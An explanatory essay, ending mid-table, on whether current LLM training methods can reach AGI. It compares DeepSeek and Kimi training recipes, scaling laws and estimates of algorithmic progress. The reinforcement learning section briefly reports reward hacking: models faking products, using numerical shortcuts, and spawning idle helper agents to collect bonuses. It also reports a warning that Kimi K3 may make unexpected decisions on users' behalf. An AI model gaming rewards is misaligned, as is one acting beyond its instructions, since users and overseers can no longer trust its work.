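# Can Today's LLM Training Methods Reach AGI, and How Much Do New Training Recipes Change the Outlook?

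## What a training recipe is, and what it means for one to scale to AGI

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, which are billions of numbers set by training. In training, the developer's computers run the model on data, measure how far off its output is, shift every parameter slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeat this about a million times. The training recipe is everything that determines how training goes except the amount of computing: the model's architecture, the data, the objectives, the order of the stages, and the settings. Developers change their recipes often, and some observers say today's recipe differs substantially from the one used six months ago.

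People in the field disagree sharply about whether this work will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly, probably more than it seems, because they mean different things by "current methods" and "AGI".

### How developers make a model

The companies with the strongest models publish little about their recipes. One of the fullest public accounts is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest is a "mixture of experts" with about 375 billion parameters. A router sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so each token uses only about 23.6 billion parameters.

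Pre-training comes first and gives the model most of its knowledge. The model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. Grammar, chemistry and arithmetic all help with prediction, so the model can learn them without being taught them directly. For example, a system that can add is better at predicting the last line of a worked sum. The K2-Horizon flagship was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, of which about 10 trillion were synthetic, meaning generated by models.

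Everything after pre-training broadly counts as post-training, though many developers now call the first part mid-training. Mid-training keeps the same objective as pre-training but changes the data. K2-Horizon's mid-training used 1.9 trillion more carefully selected tokens, with more reasoning, more code and records of AI agents at work, and increased the length of text the model can handle at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training of frontier models, the most capable of their time, now generally includes such a stage. The paper's explanation is that pre-training data contain almost no examples of agents doing things, and that a very long course of imitation later on can make the model harder to improve by reinforcement learning.

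That imitation is called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. The calculation is nearly the same as in pre-training, but the objective measures only how well the model predicts the answer's tokens, given the request (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026).

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an answer to copy, for example in a coding sandbox or with a search engine. A verifier scores the outcome, and training makes the behaviour behind successful attempts more likely. When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as running a program's tests, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The K2-Horizon team trained five copies of its flagship this way, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following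 instructions (including knowing when to abstain). It then merged the five sets of parameters into one model, which took a few minutes, and used a round of supervised fine-tuning to fix the remaining gaps. Fine-tuning usually comes before reinforcement learning. The recipe also varied within the model family. When reinforcement learning on mathematics made the smallest model's outputs lose their variety, the team switched to alternating mathematics with coding.

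After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed, but its performance can still improve. A reasoning model works through a problem at length in intermediate text before it answers, and its answers often improve when it can write more of this text. This thinking uses compute every time the model runs, separate from the compute used in training, although post-training is largely what makes the thinking worthwhile.

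### Training compute and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. The standard approximation, which *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) states in its usual form, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training procedure works backwards to find out how to adjust it. In a mixture of experts, N counts only the parameters active on a token. For the K2-Horizon flagship, pre-training therefore took

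6 × 23.59 billion × 15.10 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The same team's 32-billion-parameter model has less than a tenth of the flagship's total parameters. But it uses all of them on every token and was trained on 21.9 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the flagship's. A third model in the family was trained on the same data with about a seventh of that compute, mostly because its architecture is sparser. *K2-Horizon* reports that it scored only 1.2 to 3.7 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter model on four standard tests at the end of pre-training. So compute alone doesn't determine how good a model is. Researchers express such savings as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old recipe's compute would have to rise to match the new recipe's performance.

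The formula also works for mid-training, which adds about 13% for the flagship, and supervised fine-tuning, which adds about 2%. It fits reinforcement learning badly, because the model must also generate many attempts, and the compute this takes depends on their number and length. Pre-training still took most of K2-Horizon's compute, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says that over the past year the later stages have started to match and overtake pre-training in compute, though it gives no figures. If this is right, a 6ND estimate from pre-training alone could miss half or more of a frontier model's training compute.

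What does the compute buy? The usual yardstick in pre-training is the loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable, so there is a floor, the irreducible loss L₀. The part above the floor follows, to a good approximation, a power law:

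reducible loss = L − L₀ = A × C^(−a).

*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) fits a curve of exactly this form. Researchers obtain such curves by training many small models. For example, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) trained models with 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, using four different amounts of data for each size, and found the lowest loss for every compute budget.

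*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lays out a simpler assumption from which the power law in compute follows. The assumption is that the reducible loss is the sum of two terms, one shrinking as N^(−i) because bigger models fit better, and the other as D^(−k) because models learn more from more data. A fixed budget fixes the product N × D, so a bigger model must be trained on fewer tokens. At the best split between model size and data, both terms fall as a power of compute with exponent ik/(i + k). As an illustration, if i and k were both 0.3, the exponent would be 0.15, and ten times the compute would remove about 29% of the reducible loss.

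The original study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), used a formula with no floor and found an exponent of about 0.05. With an exponent that small, ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11%, and halving the loss takes roughly 600,000 times the compute. The law is useful because it is regular enough for a laboratory to estimate how well a large model will predict text before paying to train it.

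The values of A, a and L₀ are specific to a recipe, so changing the data or the architecture requires a new curve. Even with a fixed recipe, fitting the curve takes care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues saw no law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings per model size, but they got an accurate one with 256.

More importantly, pre-training loss does not measure ability. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data on how task performance changes with pre-training loss and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases. As loss falls, performance on some tasks improves suddenly, and on others it gets worse for a while. Still, earlier work that *Small-Scale Experiments* builds on found that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, whatever their size or architecture, if the pre-training data stay the same. But nobody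 can say in advance which capabilities come with a given loss, or what loss would correspond to AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, complains in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that people treat scaling laws as properties of the universe when they are empirical observations, like Moore's Law. He is right that they are empirical observations, but that alone doesn't show that they are about to fail.

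### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Notes from the Circus, *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*). Genewein and colleagues set a lower bar, roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take a well-educated adult as the standard and try to make it measurable. They score ten equally weighted abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

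The same model can count as AGI under one of these definitions but not another. A model that excelled at everything on the list by Hendrycks and colleagues, but retained nothing from one job to the next, would score 90% and so wouldn't be AGI by their definition. It may well pass the median-person test, which requires only most tasks. Whether it met the charter's definition would depend on how much paid work can be done with good notes in place of memory. If the model had perfect memory but no body, it could score 100%, because the scale deliberately excludes physical skills, but it would still fall short of the charter's definition if manual jobs made up enough of the economy.

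The public argument in September 2026 had this problem. Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said it was too early to declare that, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. The institute, which Legg helps direct, requires AGI to have all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Huang had earlier used a much lower standard, an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. By a standard like that, present methods may already have reached AGI, and there is little left to ask about whether they scale to it.

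### Three questions in one

Suppose everyone settles on a definition. "Will current methods scale to AGI?" can still mean any of these:

- Would today's exact recipe produce AGI if developers only added compute?
- Would it do so if they also kept refining the recipe at the pace that is now usual?
- Does AGI need a different way of learning altogether?

A training recipe can't stay entirely frozen as compute grows. At best, one can hold fixed a set of rules for scaling it up. Suppose K2-Horizon's flagship were trained with a hundred times the compute. If model and data grow at the same rate, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* recommends, the new model needs ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, about 151 trillion. Two thirds of the present 15 trillion tokens are already synthetic, and if nearly all the new ones were too, it's unclear whether the recipe would still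 be the same. The settings would also have to change, since the team lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) as models grow.

Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the present paradigm, without changes, is insufficient for human-level AGI. This is less useful as a forecast than it seems, because no developer plans to leave its methods unchanged.

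The main disagreement is over refinement. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a later essay by Genewein, describes researchers as divided on whether extending existing architectures can fix the models' weaknesses or whether that will take fundamentally new approaches. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, is among those who doubt that extending them will be enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that "just" scaling LLMs will not give human-level AI. Taken literally, that rules out only the frozen recipe, and many people who expect refined LLMs to succeed could agree with it. His actual position goes further, and his reasons concern what present methods may lack.

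The line between a refinement and a different way of learning is also blurred. Genewein and colleagues call topics with a large and active research community working on frontier-scale models "evolutions" of the current paradigm, and completely novel architectures or optimisation procedures "paradigm shifts". This distinction depends partly on what researchers choose to work on, so an idea could move from one category to the other because more people took it up. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* suggests a more useful approach, which is to think of a family tree and ask how recent the last common ancestor of AGI and today's LLMs is. It might be the chatbot of 2022, the transformer architecture of 2017, or deep learning around 2010. This makes novelty a matter of degree, which seems right.

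Two accounts from Google DeepMind show how much depends on the label. Co-founder Demis Hassabis said in a January 2026 interview, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", such as continual learning (lasting learning from experience after deployment), better memory and longer context windows. The report by Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, names nearly the same gaps but classifies them as evolutions of the current paradigm.

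Suppose that in a few years a laboratory fills those gaps. It pre-trains a transformer on text much as before, adds a memory that the model updates while it works, and everyone agrees that the result is AGI. One observer concludes that current methods did not scale, because reaching AGI took a breakthrough in memory, while another concludes that they did, because the system is still an LLM with an improved recipe. They agree on what the laboratory built, what it cost and what it can do, but if they had bet in 2026 on whether "current methods" would reach AGI, each would now think they had won.

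## How much the recipe changes in six months

The six-month claim has no single yes-or-no answer, because a recipe has dozens of parts and there is no agreement on how many must change before it counts as different. But some developers who release their models openly describe their methods in enough detail to compare recipes part by part. Some parts change within months, while others have hardly changed since 2020.

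### The main additions since 2020

The core of the recipe took its present shape in 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3. GPT-3 was a transformer, a network that processes each token using information from earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention. It had 175 billion parameters, and its training consisted essentially of pre-training on about 300 billion tokens.

That was far too little text for so many parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* corrected the balance in 2022 with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter instead of GPT-3's two. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests in a February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, that the mistake lasted two years because it cost little until training runs became very large, and because finding it took a series of expensive runs.

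Also in 2022, developers began training chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and reinforcement learning makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the second model predicts people will like. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained this way. Mixture-of-experts models, an older idea, spread widely among open models in 2024 and 2025.

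OpenAI introduced reasoning models with o1 in September 2024 but didn't publish its training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method with its R1 model. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, a program checks them, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right and each right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the right answers more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25. (DeepSeek's version also rescales these weights.) If the answers are all right or all wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. According to *AI software progress*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks.

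Checking a final answer works well for mathematics problems and short programs. The next step was to train on longer tasks, in which the model has to use tools and react to what happens. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described an early open recipe of this kind in *Kimi K2* (2025), published that July. It generated examples of tool use on a large scale, and then applied reinforcement learning in both real and synthetic environments. (Kimi K2 is unrelated to K2-Horizon.)

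### DeepSeek from V3.2 to V4

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 (UNU, *Inside DeepSeek's End of Year AI Breakthrough*, 2025) and a preview of V4 less than five months later, on April 24, 2026 (Muller, *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*, 2026). The V4 column below describes V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models.

| Part of the recipe | V3.2, December 2025 | V4, April 2026 | Changed? |
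|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design | Transformer with mixture of experts; 37 billion of 671 billion parameters active | Same design; 49 billion of 1.6 trillion active | Mainly in size |
| Attention and links between layers | Sparse attention; standard residual connections | Two compressed forms of attention; new residual connections | Yes |
| Pre-training objective | Predict the next token and one more after it | Same | No |
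| Pre-training data | V3's collection, about 15 trillion tokens | Expanded to 33 trillion, with more long documents | Yes |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Muon for most parameters | Yes |
| Post-training stages | Specialist models, then mixed reinforcement learning | Specialist models, then distillation into one | Partly |
| Reinforcement learning tasks | Separate domains, such as mathematics, coding and agent work | Similar domains; the model also learns to judge open-ended answers | Partly |
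| Context length | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | Yes |

The most fundamental change is to attention. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one and keeps a stored entry for each, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. V4 alternates between two shortcuts. Some layers merge the entries of every four tokens and then use only the 1,024 most relevant merged entries. Others merge the entries of every 128 tokens and use all the merged entries, about 7,800 for a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that at that length, each new token takes 27% of the computation it took in V3.2, and the stored entries take 10% of the memory.

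DeepSeek also rebuilt the residual connections, which add each layer's result to a running total and pass it to the next layer. V4 keeps four running totals in parallel and mixes them with a matrix that has no negative entries and whose rows and columns each sum to 1. This prevents the mixing itself from amplifying the signal across the 61 layers. The new optimizer, Muon, which turns measured errors into parameter adjustments, treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and evens out the adjustment across the matrix's directions.

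DeepSeek says that V4's post-training "largely mirrored" V3.2's, with one important substitution. For both models, it trained a separate specialist for each domain by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. V3.2 then went through a final round of reinforcement learning on a mixture of domains, which DeepSeek replaced with on-policy distillation for V4. In this method, the final model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards those of the relevant specialist. More than ten specialists served as teachers. Distillation gives feedback on every token, whereas an automatic check gives only a single zero to a mathematics answer that goes wrong halfway.

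Some of the changes fixed problems that arose during training. V4's loss repeatedly jumped, and restarting from an earlier point didn't prevent more jumps. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert sub-networks, which the router seemed to make worse. Its two remedies were to choose experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters whenever a jump occurs and to cap certain values at 10. DeepSeek admits that it doesn't fully understand why they work.

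V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, has about a third of V3.2's active parameters, yet after pre-training it beat V3.2 on 17 of the 24 tests in DeepSeek's comparison. It also trained on about twice as many tokens, so the improvement can't all be due to better methods. It did worse on several tests of mathematics, coding and language, for example scoring 57.4 to V3.2's 60.5 on a set of competition mathematics problems.

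### Kimi from K2 to K3

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 on January 27, 2026 and K3 on July 16, 2026, at intervals of about six months. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) gives the last two dates and also lists an intermediate version, K2.6, in April.

| Part of the recipe | K2, July 2025 | K2.5, January 2026 | K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
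| Basic design | Transformer with mixture of experts; 32 billion of 1.04 trillion parameters active | Same language model, with a vision encoder added | Same basic design; 104 billion of 2.8 trillion active |
| Attention and links between layers | Compressed full attention; standard residual connections | Same | Mostly linear attention; new residual connections |
| Pre-training data | 15.5 trillion tokens of text | About 15 trillion more, of text and images | Revised mixture of text and images |
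| Optimizer | MuonClip | Same | Per-Head Muon |
| Post-training stages | Fine-tuning, then joint reinforcement learning | Same order; fine-tuning on text only, then text and images together | Fine-tuning, nine reinforcement-learned specialists, then distillation into one |
| Reinforcement learning tasks | Tool use in real and synthetic environments | Adds visual tasks and directing teams of agents | General, agentic and coding tasks, each at three levels of effort |
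| Context length | 128,000 tokens | 262,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |

Moonshot did not change the language model's design in the first six months. It took a copy of K2 from near the end of pre-training and continued training it on new data. Most of the new methods came after that. For example, Moonshot found that fine-tuning on text alone prepared the model for visual tasks better than adding hand-designed visual examples did. After reinforcement learning on images, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in text, rose from 84.7% to 86.4%. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) presents this as skill carrying over from images to text. That may be right, but a before-and-after comparison can't show whether the same amount of extra training on text would have helped as much.

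Between K2.5 and K3, almost every row of the table changed. Three quarters of K3's attention layers no longer keep a list of earlier tokens. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a close reading of the technical report and the code, works through the algebra. Attention gives each earlier token i a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, both vectors, and the current token looks them up with a query q. If one leaves out a normalising step called softmax, the result is

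Σ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ = qᵀS, where S = Σ kᵢvᵢᵀ.

S is a matrix of fixed size, 128 by 128 for each attention head, so the model can add a token to S and then discard the token's own entry. Processing the millionth token takes no more computation than processing the tenth. But tokens become harder to tell apart once they share a matrix. K3 reduces this problem by letting old contents fade at learned rates and by erasing what a new token's key would already retrieve. It also keeps full attention in 24 of its 93 layers, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*.

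Moonshot even reversed how it builds the vision encoder, the part that turns images into something the language model can use. K2.5's encoder started from an existing pre-trained model, but six months later Moonshot trained K3's from scratch. According to Diogenes's research notes, *Kimi K3*, it did this for stability, because starting from the existing model caused frequent spikes during training. The new encoder performs about as well on vision tests as the old one.

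*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, uses fitted scaling curves to estimate that K3's new architecture, data and training methods together reach the same loss as K2's recipe with about 2.5 times less compute. Spread evenly over the year between the two models, that is a gain of roughly 1.6 times every six months. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data, and because it measures only loss, it leaves out whatever the new post-training added.

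Developers also copy each other, so the field's recipe changes faster than any one company could change it alone. Moonshot used DeepSeek's compressed attention in K2 but halved the number of attention heads from 128 to 64. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), an engineer's notes, explains that with texts of 128,000 tokens, the extra heads would have increased the computation needed to run the model by 83% while reducing loss by about 1%. DeepSeek in turn adopted Muon for V4, nine months after Moonshot had used a version of it for a trillion-parameter model. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces K3's method of balancing work among its experts to DeepSeek-V3, and notes that both companies reworked residual connections in 2026, in different ways.

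Labs agree less on how to combine specialists. DeepSeek and Moonshot now distil them into one model, and DeepSeek argues that merging their parameters directly often makes performance worse. But *K2-Horizon* describes merging them directly and reports that its flagship was the best or second-best open model on most agentic and coding benchmarks, so the choice between merging and distillation looks far from settled.

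### What closed laboratories disclose

Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could fill in these tables for their models. The documents these companies publish with a new model mostly cover safety tests and benchmark results. They describe training data in broad categories and generally leave out parameter counts, token counts, optimizers and the mixture of reinforcement learning tasks. Outside researchers can sometimes infer one row. For example, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training for GPT-5, using a smaller model than GPT-4.5. That helps show where the compute went, but not whether the attention mechanism or the optimizer was new.

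The open reports may give a delayed view of closed recipes. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best closed models in reasoning by about three to six months. But models with similar scores can be trained by different methods. If staff at a closed laboratory say their recipe has changed beyond recognition since the spring, they could be right, and no outsider could confirm it.

### Reinforcement learning environments

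An environment is a place where a model can practise a task and receive a score. One for software repair might contain a program with a known bug, a terminal where the model can edit and run the code, and a set of hidden tests. The model works until it finishes or runs out of steps. The tests then run, and their result becomes the reward. Other environments imitate a company's customer database, a web browser or an office computer.

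To build one, developers have to write or generate the tasks, package the software so that it starts in the same state every time, and design the check. The check needs the most care, because reinforcement learning strengthens anything that earns reward, including cheating. When Moonshot trained K3 to speed up programs for graphics chips, it compared the model's versions with experts' versions for correctness and speed. It also penalised tricks such as storing inputs from earlier runs or reducing numerical precision. In web development tasks, projects earned no reward if they failed to build or faked the requested product.

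Moonshot trained K2.5 to split large jobs among helper agents, using tasks too big for one agent to finish within the allowed number of steps. If the reward depends only on the final result, a model tends to learn to do everything itself. A bonus for creating helpers fixes that, but the model can then collect the bonus by creating dozens of helpers with nothing useful to do. So Moonshot added a second bonus for subtasks that helpers completed, and reduced both bonuses to zero over the course of training, so that only the result counted in the end. On a benchmark of broad web searches, the team of agents scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster.

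Many useful tasks have no automatic check. For those, DeepSeek writes a list of grading criteria and has a model judge the answers against it. In V4, the model being trained is also the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek says this needs only a little human grading. However, the model may fail to detect faults in its own answers for the same reasons it produced them.

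Running environments is also an engineering problem. Moonshot created 51.2 million of them for K3's training and evaluation, from about 1.5 million different software images. It ran each one in a lightweight virtual machine because ordinary containers, which share the host computer's operating system, sometimes crashed or locked up when agents behaved aggressively. An environment can sit idle for up to about 98% of its lifetime while the model generates output, so Moonshot built a way to pause one in 133 milliseconds and resume it in 49 milliseconds. Moonshot can also copy a finished environment so that the judge can work on the copy without changing the original.

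Hardware failures can distort what a model learns. If an interrupted attempt restarts from scratch, short attempts are more likely to finish, so training favours short answers. To prevent this, DeepSeek saves each token as the model writes it, so that an interrupted attempt can resume where it stopped.

The choice of training tasks also affects how the finished model behaves. Moonshot AI warns in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and attributes this to the emphasis on long, difficult tasks in training.

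Building environments has become an industry. For a January 2026 guide to the field, Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at environment startups, newer AI companies and frontier laboratories. Laboratories don't publish what they spend on environments. Byrnes estimates that they spend billions of dollars a year on expert human data, but this is only a rough indication of what environments cost. The figure covers many other kinds of training data besides the tasks and grading criteria that experts write, and it excludes computing power.

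### Which parts of the claim hold up

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, that frontier companies regularly find changes that save compute, most often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10. This fits the six-month claim well, since at that rate six months would bring several changes worth adopting, though perhaps no single one that an outsider would notice.

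Byrnes thinks that the core learning algorithm has changed much less than such talk suggests. He estimates that all the changes to it from 2018 to early 2026, including mixtures of experts but not the transformer itself or the correction of 2022, probably made training less than ten times as efficient. He sees more change in data, long contexts and additions such as reinforcement learning, which he doesn't think can be expressed as efficiency. He also says that he wrote quickly and has no experience training LLMs, and the main study he relies on stops in mid-2023. His essay is therefore weak evidence about the attention and residual designs of 2026. Still, the basic-design rows in both tables support his view.

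The landmarks listed in Astral Codex Ten also came years apart, not every six months. Five years passed between the transformer and chatbots trained on human preferences, and two more before reasoning models. But the six-month claim is mostly about ordinary changes, which a list of landmarks leaves out by design.

The claim holds for post-training. In all three intervals, the developers changed what the model practised or how they combined the results, and they at least doubled the context length. They also changed the pre-training data each time. For architecture and optimizers, it depends on whether the six months include a new base model. Moonshot took a year to replace K2's design, and DeepSeek took about 16 months to replace V3's. If those gaps are typical, a randomly chosen six-month window has between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of containing a new design from a given developer.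 For Kimi's architecture, the claim would have looked exaggerated in January 2026 and about right in July.

Every model in both tables is a transformer that gets most of its knowledge by predicting text, as GPT-3 did in 2020, so the claim is false for the core of the recipe.

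## How a recipe change is converted into compute

A new optimizer, a cleaner data set and a round of reinforcement learning have no natural unit in common. The compute-equivalent gain supplies one. If the old recipe needs compute C_old to reach some score, and the new recipe reaches it with C_new, the gain is

G = C_old / C_new.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the recipe's efficiency gain over a reference recipe. If a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP using a recipe four times as efficient as last year's, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP relative to last year's recipe. The figure needs a reference recipe, just as a price adjusted for inflation needs a base year.

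When the yardstick is pre-training loss, the conversion follows from the scaling law. Suppose two recipes have the same exponent a and the same irreducible loss, and differ only in the constant A. Setting their losses equal gives

G = (A_old / A_new)^(1/a).

Because a is small, 1/a is large, so a slight improvement in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. A recipe that removes 5% of the reducible loss at every scale has the same effect as using 1.4 times the compute if a is 0.15, but 2.8 times if a is 0.05. A small error in the fitted exponent can therefore cause a large error in the estimated gain. If the two recipes have different exponents, G changes with the amount of compute, so a single number can't describe the gain.

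### What reasoning was worth in o1

Epoch AI used benchmark scores to measure the gain made by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, because thinking at length before answering improves the model's answers but doesn't lower its loss on ordinary text.

The analysis fitted a curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores. The curve is S-shaped because scores can't exceed 100%. It then took o1's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on, would have needed to match it. Dividing that estimate by GPT-4o's actual compute gave a gain of about 9×. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute, so OpenAI got the equivalent of a ninefold larger training run with far less compute than such a run would have needed.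 Early reasoning models showed gains of the same order on two sets of mathematics problems.

Some of this gain came from training and some from the extra thinking that o1 does on every question. To separate them, Epoch AI examined Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. It assumed that this model was the previous version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning training added. The total gain was again around 10×, though the estimates ranged from 1× to 100×. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, or about 3.2× each, since gains multiply.

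Even this split is approximate, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so part of the training share is probably longer thinking too. Extended thinking then multiplies the output by another 10 to 20, which adds to the cost each time the model runs. A larger pre-training run would also have raised running costs, but by less. With nine times the compute, split evenly between model size and data, a model would have three times the parameters and cost about three times as much per token.

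Epoch AI calls its own method "quite suspicious" in several respects. Newer GPT models had better pre-training recipes as well as more compute, so compute alone doesn't explain the rise in the fitted curve. If the recipe had stayed the same, GPT-4o would have needed even more compute to match o1, so 9× may be too low. The data are also sparse, and Epoch AI couldn't fit a good curve for the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok models. Some test questions may have leaked into training data. It is also uncertain which model each reasoning model was built from. OpenAI's later o3, for example, may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o.

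The choice of test matters at least as much. With the largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as high on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models. Models got little better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning models do best on such tasks, so the average gain on real work could well be smaller. A compute-equivalent gain therefore applies only to a particular recipe on a particular test. For o1, the evidence supports little more than a gain of roughly ten times on hard questions with checkable answers.

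### Estimating a yearly rate

Researchers compare models released at different times to measure how fast changes accumulate, which the value of one change doesn't show. They have two main ways of doing this.

The simpler way is to draw lines through models of equal ability. One picks a score, finds the models that reached it, and keeps each model that needed less training compute than any before it. Plotting their compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates gives a line whose slope is the yearly rate at which the required compute falls. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did this for models from 2023 to 2025, at a series of ability levels, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The required compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year in an average that used Scher's own weights.

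Each line rests on only a handful of models, which makes its estimate unreliable. One of Scher's lines implies a rate of 30,000× a year. Anson Ho gives a more extreme example in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, but used around five times less compute. If that were a trend, compute efficiency would improve fivefold every month, or 5¹² (about 244 million) times in a year. Nobody's methods improved that fast. xAI had probably just used a lot of compute for the performance it got.

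These lines also measure catching up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls once some model has it. Followers know the goal is reachable, and they can train on the leader's outputs. A leader trying to reach a new level with the same compute has neither advantage, so its recipe may improve more slowly than the rate these lines show.

The other way is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. A simple version is

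score = k × log₁₀(C) + g × t + constant,

where t is the release date in years. A year of better recipes adds g points, and it would take g/k factors of ten in compute to add as many, so the yearly gain is 10^(g/k). If ten times the compute adds 10 points, and each year adds 5 points at the same compute, recipes improve by 10^0.5, or about 3.2×, a year.

This uses more of the data but depends more on assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that every developer's methods were equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that this could bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also have the most chips, the fit attributes some of the benefit of their methods to compute, which makes k too large and the yearly gain too small. If developers with weak methods compensate with extra chips, the error is reversed. Ho reports that the true growth rate could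 be as much as nine times slower than his paper's estimate, and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". For example, growth nine times slower than 3× a year is about 13% a year.

Developers' methods differ greatly at any one time. In September 2026 the AI company Magic announced that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, then less than five months old, with about 50 times less compute, at a cost of roughly half a million dollars. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) also reports that a run ten times larger beat every openly available base model at predicting text. A trend line through V4-Pro and the model that matched it would imply that training efficiency improves more than 30,000× a year. Under a statistical model in which all developers' methods are equally efficient at any one time, the gap would have to be treated as noise.

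Ho's essay also collects the main published estimates. Ho and colleagues made one in 2024, using models released between 2012 and 2023, and another in 2025, using three methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker published theirs in 2025. The last column below shows the gain over six months if progress is steady, which is the square root of the yearly figure.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range per year | Gain per six months |
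|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× | 2.4× |
| The same study, ordinary least squares | Mostly pre-training | 20× | 7× to 40× | 4.5× |
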